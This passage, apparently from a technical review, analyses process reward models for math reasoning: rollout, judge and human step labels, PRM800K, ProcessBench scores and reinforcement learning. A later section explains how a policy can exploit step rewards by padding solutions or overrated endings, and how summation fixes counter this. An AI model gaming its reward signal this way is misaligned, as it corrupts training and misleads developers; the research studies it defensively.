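Chen and colleagues also tested how much the rollouts help BiRM by training its value head on three kinds of label and keeping the rest of the method the same. The kind that takes the least compute copies the final outcome onto every step and needs no rollouts.

| Value labels | MATH-500, best of 128 | MATH-500, best of 512 | Gaokao2023, best of 128 | Gaokao2023, best of 512 |
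|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied outcome | 61.8% | 61.1% | 46.8% | 49.4% |
| Hard labels, 8 rollouts | 62.1% | 62.8% | 47.3% | 49.7% |
| Soft labels, 8 rollouts | 62.4% | 63.4% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

These results are for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Gaokao2023 is a set of Chinese university entrance problems that the training data didn't cover. Soft labels score higher than hard ones here, as expected for a head that predicts success, but by less than one point. They also beat copied outcomes by an average of 1.2 points, or 0.6 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

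Even the largest gap, 2.3 points on MATH-500 with 512 candidates, is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same copied-outcome model scores 63.0% on that test instead of 61.1%, which would reduce the gap to 0.4 points. All three versions also included the judge's correctness labels, which may have made up for some of what the copied labels lack.

Any study of rollout labels should therefore include copied outcomes as a baseline when the task is to choose among finished solutions. Spreading the solutions over more problems also helped. With copied labels and about 120,000 solutions in total, Chen and colleagues got 61.3% on MATH-500 (best of 128) from 15,000 problems with eight solutions each, but 57.9% from 3,750 problems with thirty each.

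### From step scores to a solution score

Best-of-N selection needs one number per solution, while a PRM produces one per step. Three rules are common:

- the *product* of all the step scores
- the *minimum*, which is the score of the weakest step
- the *last* score, from the end of the solution

Math-Shepherd used the minimum and OmegaPRM the product. The choice can change which solution wins. Suppose a PRM scores two four-step solutions as follows:

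| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.97 |

The product and the minimum prefer A, and the last score prefers B. Which of them is right depends on what the scores mean.

If each score is the probability that a step is correct, A is the better choice, because B's first step has a 30% chance of being wrong and three good steps afterwards can't fix it.

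If the scores are step values, B's 0.7 means that 70% of rollouts from the end of step 1 would have succeeded. After the last step, the chance of success is 97%, because the later steps have resolved most of the early uncertainty. Multiplying the scores would count the same uncertainty several times. A solution with a value of 0.8 after each of its four steps has an 80% chance of success, but the product of its scores is 0.41. The product also penalises longer solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36.

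Zhang and colleagues recommend using the last step's score for PRMs trained on rollout labels, and the product or minimum of the step scores for those trained on human or judge labels. They report that the last score did significantly better for several rollout-trained PRMs, but their detailed results are less clear. The table gives average best-of-8 accuracy over seven benchmarks, with solutions from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model. RLHFlow is an open-source project that followed Math-Shepherd's method.

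| PRM | Source of labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, released model | Rollouts | 64.1% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | Rollouts | 63.9% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | Rollouts | 63.1% | 64.9% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Math-Shepherd data | Rollouts | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K | Humans | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
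| Qwen team's released 7B PRM | Rollouts and judge | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.1% |

The last score is best for only one of the four PRMs trained on rollouts alone, and for none of them when the solutions come from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The recommendation against using it for the other two PRMs has better support, since it ranked worst for both.

Much of the last score's shortfall comes from MMLU STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, where it did up to 5.5 points worse than the product. Without that benchmark, the last score would have the highest average for three of the four rollout-trained PRMs in the table. The argument for using it may therefore hold only for problems like those in the training data.

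The rules also differ less in practice than in the example. Four open PRMs, including the released Math-Shepherd model, gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. For those solutions, the minimum and the last score are the same.

Scoring a solution by its last step removes much of the difference between a PRM and an ORM. When the final step states the answer, a rollout has nothing to add, so the label for that step normally depends only on whether the answer is right. This scoring method would give the mask solution full credit, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it departs from the original purpose of a PRM.

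The developer can also use the solution scores to weight a vote, adding up the scores of all the solutions with the same answer and picking the answer with the highest total. If three solutions to the pens problem answer 23 and score 0.3 each, and one answers 27 and scores 0.8, best-of-N picks 27 but the weighted vote picks 23. In Math-Shepherd, weighted voting on solutions from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model raised accuracy on MATH from 44.5% to 45.2% but lowered it on GSM8K from 93.2% to 92.4%. Wang and colleagues concluded that voting can hurt when the reward model is already strong enough for the task.

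## Testing the model against human and judge labels

To find out whether rollout labels are good enough, researchers usually train the same model on PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels, and compare the two resulting models. The result depends not only on who wrote the labels but also on OpenAI's choice of unusual solutions to label and the particular definition of a bad step it gave its annotators.

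### How OpenAI made PRM800K

Annotators read solutions to MATH problems written by a model fine-tuned from GPT-4, and rated each step positive, neutral or negative. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, because Lightman and colleagues didn't want to bias them towards one method.

A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress. Every other step was negative, so a negative label doesn't always mean a mathematical error. Annotators had to reject a correct step if checking it took pen and paper, or if it led to an obvious dead end. A final answer also had to follow from the reasoning, so the unsupported claim that a³ + b³ + c³ = (abc)² has only one solution should get a negative label, whereas rollouts would probably pass it.

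Uesato and colleagues had used a different definition for their smaller dataset of 9,856 labels on 530 GSM8K problems. Their annotators saw a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, which was either incorrect information or a step that would have to be undone before the solution could succeed. The second criterion is close to what rollouts measure.

OpenAI collected the labels in two phases. In the first, which produced about 5% of the data, annotators rated several alternatives for every next step and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, and many of the alternatives were repetitive. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and annotators stopped at the first step they rated negative. Lightman and colleagues argue that labeling up to that step takes about as much work as judging a whole solution, since an annotator without an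 answer key has to look for the first mistake either way.

One published record contains a solution for finding the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first two steps only describe a plan, and the annotator rated them neutral. In the third step, 200,000 is factored incorrectly as 2⁵ · 10⁴, which equals 320,000, and the annotator rated it negative. The annotator also rated four alternatives to that step, one of which repeated the mistake, and never had to read the rest of the solution.

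The second phase had ten rounds, and the team retrained the PRM after each one. In each round, the model sampled many solutions per problem, and the current PRM scored them. Annotators then labelled the highest-scoring solutions with wrong answers, which Lightman and colleagues call "convincing". Such a solution almost certainly contains a mistake that the PRM has missed, so labelling it should improve the PRM more than labelling an obvious failure.

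This selection makes PRM800K very different from an ordinary sample. Only 13.2% of the solutions in the second phase reached the correct answer, although 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct. In a simulation where a large PRM replaced the annotators, the team estimated that labelling convincing wrong answers was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random.

### Errors and price

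Before the second phase, annotators had to label 30 screening questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Each round then included 10 to 20 check problems, and OpenAI removed annotators whose work declined too much. OpenAI collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained after it dropped the quality-control items and the steps that annotators couldn't finish.

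OpenAI didn't publish an overall error rate for the labels. The pass mark allows quite a lot of disagreement, and *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes high agreement between annotators as difficult to achieve on this kind of task. The automatic grader also sometimes rejected right answers, so some sound solutions reached the annotators as supposed failures, though the annotators could still label their steps correctly.

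The PRM trained on this data missed some subtle errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball to hers, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with matching contents. The PRM accepted a solution that counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one per colour. The correct count is ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice moved and can return either one.

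Lightman and colleagues give no price per label, and no other published price turned up. A very rough estimate can be made from the record for the greatest common factor problem, where the annotator spent 278 seconds on seven ratings. That is about 40 seconds per rating, or 33 cents per label at an assumed $30 an hour. The GPU rental estimated earlier for EpicPRM's dataset comes to about 4 cents per step. One record is a poor basis for an average, but a developer could calculate a much better average from the released data, which includes the time spent on every solution.

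OpenAI moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into the PRM800K training set, leaving 500 for testing (now known as MATH500). A model trained on PRM800K and tested on the full MATH test set is therefore tested mostly on training problems.

### The early wins for rollout labels

Math-Shepherd was the first paper to claim that rollout labels train better PRMs than human labels. When Wang and colleagues used PRMs to choose among solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the PRM trained on their rollout labels did better on MATH than the one trained on the human labels in PRM800K.

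They offered two explanations. Their dataset was four times as large as PRM800K, and its solutions came from open models similar to the one under test, whereas PRM800K's came from GPT-4. Neither explanation is that rollout labels are more accurate than human labels. They warned that the mismatch between GPT-4's solutions and those of the tested model might make PRM800K ineffective in their setting, and they left the effect of noise in their own labels as an open question.

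The OmegaPRM team reported a similar win. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, PRMs weighted a vote over 64 solutions to each problem:

| Method | Gemini Pro, MATH500 | Gemma 2 27B, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 67.2% | 54.7% |
| Vote weighted by PRM800K model | 67.6% | 57.2% |
| Vote weighted by OmegaPRM model | 69.4% | 58.2% |

In the paper's main result, Gemini Pro's score rises from 51% to 69.4%. Plain voting accounts for 16.2 of the 18.4 points, and the PRM adds the other 2.2. The lead over human labels is 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500.

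Here too, the human-labelled solutions came from GPT-4 and the rollout-labelled ones from the policy under test. Both papers therefore compare a convenient dataset with one that doesn't match the policy. A developer may face exactly this choice, but the comparison provides little evidence about the accuracy of the labels.

### Rollouts, a judge and people

Zhang and colleagues ran the most informative comparison. They trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on each kind of label. To produce the judge labels, they used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to check every step of the same 860,000 solutions that had rollout labels. The best-of-8 column is an average over seven benchmarks.

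| Labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| LLM judge (same data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| No PRM, majority vote | – | 66.2% | – |

The two columns rank the models in opposite order. The model trained on rollout labels was the best at choosing solutions and the worst at finding mistakes.

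The F1 scores differ by 16.4 points, but the best-of-8 scores differ by only one point. No PRM in the table beat majority vote, even though at least one of the eight solutions was right for 74.7% of problems. A selector that always picked a correct solution when there was one would have scored 8.5 points higher than majority vote.

Most of the one-point lead comes from a single benchmark, Minerva Math, where the rollout-trained PRM scored 41.9% and the human-trained one 37.1%. Minerva Math has only 272 problems, so the difference is 13 problems. On the other six benchmarks, the average lead is under 0.4 points.

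All these PRMs used the product of their step scores as the scoring rule. In the previous section's comparison, the choice of rule changed a PRM's average by 0.4 to 1.8 points, so using a different rule for each model could have changed the best-of-8 order.

The ProcessBench result is much more solid, and breaking it down by difficulty shows where the rollout labels fail:

| Part of ProcessBench | F1, rollouts | F1, judge | F1, human |
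|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.0 | 60.9 | 68.2 |
| MATH | 47.3 | 49.5 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.4 | 39.4 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 19.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |

On grade-school problems, rollout labels did best. On olympiad problems, they were far behind human labels that covered only MATH.

On OlympiadBench, the model trained on rollouts rejected 58.7% of the sound solutions, compared with 12.7% for the model trained on human labels. This is consistent with false negative labels, which are common on hard problems, although completers also repair mistakes, which should make the model more lenient. The choice of cut-off may raise the rejection rate further. If a tester chooses the cut-off on GSM8K, where correct steps have values near 1, many correct steps in olympiad solutions will fall below it.

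A PRM trained from the same base model on Math-Shepherd's data failed in the opposite way. On Omni-MATH, it passed 95.0% of sound solutions but located 4.0% of the errors. Both sets of labels came from rollouts, so rollout labels can be too lenient or too strict, depending on the problems and the completer.

### When a better verifier loses best-of-N

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversed order to solutions that reach a right answer through a wrong step. Suppose only one of eight solutions to an olympiad problem has the right answer, and it includes an unjustified claim. A PRM that detects the unjustified claim gives that solution a low score and may select one with a wrong answer and a less visible mistake, which Best-of-8 counts as a failure. A PRM that misses the claim selects the solution with the right answer, which Best-of-8 counts as a success.

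Best-of-N can therefore overstate how well a PRM checks reasoning. The overstatement should grow with problem difficulty, because solutions that reach the right answer contain wrong steps far more often on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones.

It is less clear that this caused the reversal in the Qwen experiment. If it did, the rollout-trained PRM should have had its biggest advantage on the hardest problems. But on OlympiadBench, where 27% of solutions with correct answers had flawed reasoning, the human-trained PRM scored slightly higher in best-of-8 selection (44.0% versus 43.6%). The researchers also didn't test the explanation directly by checking the reasoning in the solutions each PRM chose.

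The evidence that PRMs miss such flaws is much stronger. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer but a wrong step. The counts below come from the percentages Zhang and colleagues report for each part of the benchmark.

| PRM | Training labels | Errors located, out of 521 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 19 (4%) |
| Math-Shepherd, released model | Rollouts | 73 (14%) |
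| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human (PRM800K) | 174 (33%) |
| Qwen team's released 7B PRM | Rollouts and judge | 290 (56%) |
| Qwen team's released 72B PRM | Rollouts and judge | 342 (66%) |

The 4% and 33% results come from PRMs trained from the same base model. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data almost never locates the mistake when the answer is right, but a developer would hardly notice this from best-of-8 scores, which are 64.3% and 64.9% for the two models.

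### Scoring the answer instead of the reasoning

A PRM can also drift towards judging only the final answer. Four open PRMs gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions: Math-Shepherd, Skywork's 7B model and both versions of EurusPRM. The Qwen team's own PRMs did this much less often.

The lowest step score determines a solution's score when step scores are combined by taking their minimum, and it has a large effect when they are multiplied. If the lowest score usually falls on the step that states the answer, the PRM is selecting solutions much as an ORM would. Zhang and colleagues blame such behavior on developers tuning PRMs to do well at best-of-N, which evaluates only final answers.

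The training labels could produce the same pattern without that tuning. In the pens example, the last step has the lowest soft label even though the mistake is in the step before. Rollouts that start from an early wrong step may correct the mistake, but they usually can't once the solution has stated a wrong answer. EurusPRM moves even further from labeling individual steps, because it derives its step rewards from a model trained on labels for whole solutions.

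Selection accuracy alone can't reveal this drift. In the best-of-8 test, the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter ORM scored 68.9% and its PRM of the same size scored 69.3%, but on ProcessBench the ORM had an F1 of 38.9 and the PRM had 78.3.

### What the comparison left unmatched

Only the rollout and judge models were trained on the same problems and solutions, so the 6.4-point difference in their F1 scores is good evidence about those two labelling methods. The difference still depends on the judge and the completers. The Qwen team's judge had 72 billion parameters, and a model trained on a weaker judge's labels might have scored lower than the rollout model.

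The human-trained model differed in almost everything else:

- PRM800K covers only MATH problems, and the Qwen data covers a much broader set.
- GPT-4 wrote one set of solutions, and Qwen2-Math models wrote the other.
- OpenAI selected convincing wrong answers, while the Qwen team used ordinary samples.
- The human-labelled set was less than a third as large by the team's count. But that count of 264,000 exceeds the number of solutions in PRM800K, so the "samples" probably aren't the same unit.
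- OpenAI's annotators rejected some correct steps because they were hard to verify.

The smaller dataset and the unfamiliar solutions should have hurt the human-trained model, but the selection of convincing wrong answers should have helped it, perhaps by a lot, given the estimated 2.6-fold gain in data efficiency. The experiment can't show how much of the human-trained model's lead on ProcessBench comes from human labelling and how much from OpenAI's choice of steps to label.

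Results from other policies suggest that the mismatch in solutions matters for selection. On MATH problems, a PRM trained on PRM800K beat majority vote by 8.6 points when choosing among GPT-4's solutions, 2.5 with Gemma 2's and 0.4 with Gemini Pro's, and lost to it by 0.2 with Qwen's. The annotators had read only GPT-4's solutions. But the comparison is confounded because OpenAI's PRM was based on GPT-4 and chose among 1,860 solutions, and because stronger policies leave less room for improvement.

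A fairer experiment would take PRM800K's solutions, relabel them with rollouts and with a judge, and train the same model on each set of labels. At the 18,000 tokens estimated earlier for a ten-step solution, the rollouts for 75,000 solutions would take about 1.4 billion tokens, roughly half the estimate for Math-Shepherd. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared rollout labels with human labels on PRM800K test steps, but it didn't train PRMs on both.

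### Combining labels and using reference solutions

The Qwen team's released PRMs show that developers can outperform a model trained on PRM800K's human labels without hiring annotators. The team trained them on consensus-filtered data, keeping solutions where the judge's and rollouts' labels match on the first error. The 7-billion-parameter model's F1 is 73.5, which is 17 points higher than that of the same base model trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, it located 55.2% of errors and passed 83.0% of sound solutions, so the gain didn't come from simply rejecting more solutions. It also beat majority vote on all seven best-of-8 benchmarks, by an average of 1.4 points.

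This doesn't show that filtered labels are more accurate than human ones. The filtered set had 1.5 million samples and covered far more problems.

SPARE (single-pass annotation with reference-guided evaluation), presented at AAAI 2026, labels steps without rollouts. A language model compares the steps of a new solution with a reference solution and judges them in one pass. This method could catch the unsupported claim about the triples if the reference solution includes the missing proof.

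Judging steps against a reference solution requires worked solutions, which many problem sets with answer keys lack. The judge may also reject a correct step because the reference uses a different method, a bias that Lightman and colleagues wanted to avoid in human labellers. The older reference-based methods that did worse than rollouts in Wang and colleagues' check used string matching or models trained to test whether one sentence implies another. A modern language model should be much better at recognising when two different methods lead to the same result.

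*ScalePRM* (2025) doesn't use an answer key. It has a model verify each step several times and combines the verdicts into a label. Like extra rollouts, extra verifications reduce random errors but can't correct a mistake that the verifier makes consistently.

### Scores on ProcessBench

Zhang and colleagues published these average F1 scores in January 2025:

| Model | Used as | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
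| o1-mini | Judge | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 73.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Judge | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Judge | 58.0 |

These scores are too old to show which model is best now, though newer papers still repeat some of them. *GPRM* (2026), for example, includes the scores for o1-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Language models have become far better at mathematics since those models were tested, so a current judge should exceed 87.9, and beating GPT-4o on this benchmark is only weak evidence that a new PRM is good.

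Recent PRMs also draw more on LLM judges. GPRM generates an assessment of each step that ends in a verdict, and uses its earlier verdicts as input when it assesses the next step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, from May 2026, starts from an LLM judge and trains a PRM without step labels. It reports F1 gains over that judge of 8 points on GSM8K and up to 14 on OlympiadBench. These gains show that training improved on the judge, but not how the PRM compares with the strongest judges available.

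Judges usually write out their reasoning, while a conventional PRM scores a whole solution in one pass. A developer who has to score millions of solutions may reasonably choose the PRM to save compute, even if its F1 is lower. There is more reason to choose the stronger judge when a training set only has to be labelled once.

Like ProcessBench, PRMBench tests the detection of wrong steps in mathematics, while ViLBench covers reasoning about images. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* lists both and recommends reporting a step-level score alongside outcome accuracy, because the two metrics measure different properties.

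### A test protocol

The developer should check the rollout labels before training anything. Two people who can't see the labels mark the first error in about 200 solutions, spread across easy and hard problems, and settle their disagreements. The labels are hidden because people who start from an existing label may accept a doubtful one. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a PRM for writing software tests, researchers inspected 450 existing labels and corrected 46, or 10%, but they may have missed others for this reason.

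An overall agreement rate can also hide low agreement on one type of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for models that search for documents before answering, using labels from the judge QwQ-32B. Its researchers agreed with 84% of the judge's step labels. In a separate audit by a frontier model, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce) was 0.82 on answer steps but 0.12 on reasoning steps.

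After training, these tests separate the main ways a PRM can fail:

| Test | What to report | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-checked labels | Wrong steps labelled good and correct steps labelled bad, by difficulty | Many wrong steps labelled good: the completer repairs them. Many correct steps labelled bad: it can't finish the problem. |
| ProcessBench | Errors located and sound solutions passed, for each part | High pass rate but few errors located: too lenient. Low pass rate on hard parts only: the scores track difficulty. |
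| Right answers with wrong steps | Errors located, out of 521 | A score near zero: the PRM judges answers. |
| Best-of-N | Accuracy beside majority vote, an ORM trained on the same solutions, and the share of problems with any right answer | No gain over the ORM: the step labels add nothing to selection. Accuracy falls as N grows: the PRM overrates some wrong solutions. |
| Lowest-scoring step | Its position, separately for right and wrong answers | Usually the last step, even when the mistake came earlier: drift towards outcome scoring. |
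| Selected solutions | Share with sound reasoning, from a hand check of about 100 | Right answers but unsound reasoning: best-of-N overstates the PRM's quality. |

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tunes the ProcessBench cut-off on the GSM8K part, as is usual, but also tries judging each step by the change in score since the previous step. This second rule is worth trying with any PRM trained on rollouts, since a correct step in a hard problem may have a low score without causing a drop. If the low pass rate on hard problems disappears under this rule, the cut-off was at fault. The developer should choose the rule on separate data, because trying several on the test set and keeping the best one inflates the result.

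For best-of-N, the developer should count the problems on which only one of the two PRMs picks a correct solution. If the first PRM alone does so on b problems and the second alone on c, their scores differ by b − c problems, with a standard error of about √(b + c) when the two are equally good. For example, OmegaPRM's lead of nine problems over PRM800K would be 1.4 standard errors if b were 25 and c were 16. The OmegaPRM paper doesn't report b or c, so readers can't tell whether the lead is larger than chance would produce.

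If a judge model helped to make or filter the labels, any automated checking of the results should use a model from another family. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* calls checking with the same family a circular test. A PRM that has learned to miss the same errors as the judge will get better results when that judge checks it than when people do, and the difference will show on the hand-checked solutions.

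## Using the model on a changed policy or a different task

A PRM's rollout labels come from one completer, one policy's solutions and one kind of problem. Developers often want to use the PRM after one of these has changed, especially in reinforcement learning, which is designed to change the policy.

Labels that measure value can go out of date when the policy changes. In the pens example, the faulty subtraction had a soft label of 0.125. Suppose further training teaches the policy to check its arithmetic, and it now recovers from that mistake six times out of eight. The step's value for this policy is 0.75, but the PRM still scores it about 0.125. A correctness label would still be accurate, because the subtraction is still wrong. But a PRM trained on correctness labels can also fail on a new policy if the training data didn't include that policy's style or typical mistakes.

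Ma and colleagues tested several PRMs on solutions from four policies. The table shows how often best-of-N selection with two of those PRMs gave a correct answer on Omni-MATH.

| Policy | PRM trained on PRM800K | Released Math-Shepherd model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.8% | 12.6% |
| Phi-4 mini | 12.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.2% | 8.0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 17.6% | 15.5% |

The Math-Shepherd model scores 2.6 points higher than the other PRM on Phi-4's solutions and 6.2 points lower on Qwen3's. A developer who picked a PRM by its results with one policy could easily pick the worse one for another. The results don't include a majority-vote baseline, so they don't show whether either PRM helped.

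### Math-Shepherd in reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO, using their PRM to give a reward at the end of each step. They compared this with PPO using an ORM and with rejection sampling, which samples eight solutions per question and trains on the correct ones. The table shows accuracy when each policy generates one solution, always choosing the most probable token.

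| Training | Llama 2, GSM8K | Llama 2, MATH | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 66.6% | 19.2% | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Rejection sampling | 68.5% | 19.9% | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO with ORM | 70.8% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with PRM | 73.2% | 21.6% | 84.1% | 33.0% |

The PRM did best in all four settings. On MATH, it improved Mistral by 4.4 points, while the ORM improved it by 2.7 without any step labels. The 1.7-point difference is 85 of the 5,000 test problems. Both reward models learned from the same sampled solutions, so this is a fairer test of step labels than most. The paper gives one result per setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

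The team then used the reward models to choose among 256 solutions from the Mistral policy, before and after PPO with the PRM.

| Selection method | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH500, before | MATH500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.9% | 87.4% | 35.1% | 42.3% |
| ORM | 86.2% | 87.6% | 36.4% | 41.3% |
| PRM | 87.1% | 88.4% | 37.3% | 41.1% |
| Vote weighted by PRM | 86.3% | 89.1% | 38.3% | 43.5% |

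After the policy was trained with PPO, the PRM went from 2.2 points ahead of majority vote to 1.2 points behind on MATH500, and its lead on GSM8K shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0. Wang and colleagues warn that the initial reward model isn't good enough to supervise the stronger policy. This fits their other finding, that small reward models are poor at selecting among a larger policy's solutions.

Another possible explanation is that the policy learned to write wrong solutions that the PRM overrates. The ORM's results suggest that this isn't the full explanation. PPO used only the PRM's scores, yet the ORM also went from 1.3 points ahead of majority vote to 1.0 behind. The two reward models may share some errors, since they have the same base model and training solutions. But majority vote also became harder to beat, rising by 7.2 points as right answers became more common among the samples.

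The 1.2-point reversal on MATH500 amounts to only six problems. Weighting the vote by the PRM's scores gave the best result on both datasets, so the scores were still useful after reinforcement learning. A developer who keeps an old PRM after such training should try a weighted vote before relying on the PRM alone.

### How a policy can exploit the scores

Best-of-N can only choose among solutions that the policy already generates, whereas reinforcement learning keeps moving the policy towards text that the PRM scores highly, including text that it scores highly by mistake.

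Pan and colleagues explain why this gets harder to prevent during training. With a vocabulary of |V| tokens, there are |V|^H possible texts of length H, and a reward model is trained on a tiny share of them. As the policy changes, its text becomes less like that training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Small changes in wording can also change scores considerably. PPO usually penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, as it did in Math-Shepherd. This penalty limits the problem but also limits what the policy can learn.

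A policy can exploit step rewards even when every score is reasonable. With a reward R_k for each of K steps, the training objective is the expected total:

J = E[R_1 + R_2 + … + R_K]

Suppose a five-step solution scores 0.95 on every step, for a total of 4.75. If the policy adds five true but useless lines that also score 0.95, the total doubles to 9.5. In experiments by Setlur and colleagues, the policies that learned only to rephrase the question exploited a similar weakness.

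Rewarding the change in value removes this incentive, because the intermediate values cancel:

(V_1 − V_0) + (V_2 − V_1) + … + (V_K − V_{K−1}) = V_K − V_0

A line that leaves the value unchanged now adds nothing to the reward. The policy can still increase its reward by writing an ending that the PRM overrates, because this raises V_K. Replacing V_K with the result of a final-answer check prevents this on training problems with known answers.

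Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, valued each step by the lowest score among the steps that follow instead of the sum, so adding high-scoring steps can't raise its value. In their experiments, training on summed PRM rewards collapsed almost at once. Policies trained with the minimum reached about the same accuracy as those trained on checked answers, in about 30% as many training steps. Their best model also used answer checks for a tenth of the data, which further reduced exploitation of the PRM.

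### Why DeepSeek gave up PRMs

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a model trained to reason at length, Guo, Yang and colleagues list PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts. They knew the method well, since the lead developer of Math-Shepherd had worked on it as an intern at DeepSeek and is also an author of the R1 report. They give three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
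- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale.
- The policy ends up exploiting the PRM, and retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates the training.

For reasoning problems, they instead used rules that check the final answer and the format. They acknowledged that a PRM can rank finished solutions or guide a search, but judged the benefit too small for the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. The report gives no measurements from the PRM attempts, and they caution that these failed attempts don't prove that PRMs can't work.

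The difficulty of defining a step seems the weakest of these reasons, because OmegaPRM's team trained a useful PRM on solutions they had split into steps almost arbitrarily. The concern about label accuracy has much more support, especially on olympiad problems, where rollouts often place the error at the wrong step.

The evidence on exploitation is mixed. Step rewards beat outcome rewards in Math-Shepherd and in the work of Setlur and colleagues, and *Stop Summation* shows that one common form of exploitation has a simple fix. These experiments are good evidence that step rewards can work. But they all used policies with at most nine billion parameters, so they don't show whether step rewards are worth the effort in a run as large as DeepSeek's.

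### Relabelling with the updated policy

The obvious remedy for old labels is to make new ones with the current policy, retrain the PRM on them and repeat. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaMath Almost Zero*, went through three rounds of search and training. They started with DeepSeekMath-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model, and about 15,000 GSM8K and MATH problems with answers but no worked solutions. A small extra layer on the same network predicts the value of each prefix, from −1 for certain failure to 1 for certain success. Each round has three stages:

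1. The current model builds ten search trees for each problem, with up to 40 simulations per tree.
2. The team samples up to four right and four wrong solutions per problem from the trees, along with the estimated value of each step.
3. The model trains on the text of the right solutions and on the step values from both right and wrong ones.

The updated model then runs the next search, so the new values reflect its current abilities.

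A simulation here is shorter than a rollout. It extends a promising prefix with up to five alternative next steps. If a step completes the solution, the search scores it 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. Otherwise, it uses the value layer's prediction as the score. It then averages the score into the values of the earlier steps. This requires generating less text than finishing every solution, but errors in the value layer can end up in its next set of training labels.

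Relabelling can take as much computation as the original labelling. AlphaMath uses 15,000 problems, with ten trees per problem and 40 simulations per tree, for up to six million simulations per round. Each simulation generates five new steps, for a total of up to 30 million. At an assumed 100 tokens per step, this is up to three billion tokens per round, slightly more than the 2.5 billion estimated earlier for Math-Shepherd's whole dataset. AlphaMath reports using eight A100 GPUs but gives no total running time.

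When the model wrote a single solution per problem, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 53.6% on MATH and from 59.7% to 73.5% on GSM8K. The starting scores come from a base model with two worked examples in its prompt, so part of the gain may come from learning the format. When the team started with a model already trained on 27,000 worked solutions, two rounds raised its MATH accuracy only from 56.1% to 58.8%.

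The value layer helped further during search. On MATH, beam search reached 62.8% when it kept one partial solution at each step and 66.3% when it kept three, compared with 61.8% for a majority vote over five solutions. All three methods took between two and just over three seconds per problem.

Later rounds brought smaller gains. The search found a correct answer to 83.9% of the MATH training problems in the first round and 95.6% by the third, which left few new problems to learn from. Accuracy on the easier test problems fell in the third round, so the team stopped after that round.

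The value layer also remained overconfident on new problems. For wrong solutions to training problems, most step values from the search were near −1. On test problems, wrong solutions had a second cluster of values near 1, which means the value layer rated many of them as correct. Relabelling keeps the values up to date for the training problems, but the model still has to generalise to new problems.

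These results don't isolate the effect of the fresh labels, because the policy, its training solutions and the labels all changed together in each round. Before starting another round, a developer can check whether the old labels still fit by sampling eight rollouts from the current policy for each of 300 prefixes, which takes only 2,400 completions. If the PRM's scores no longer track the rollouts' success rates, the old labels need replacing.

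### Using fresh rollouts without a reward model

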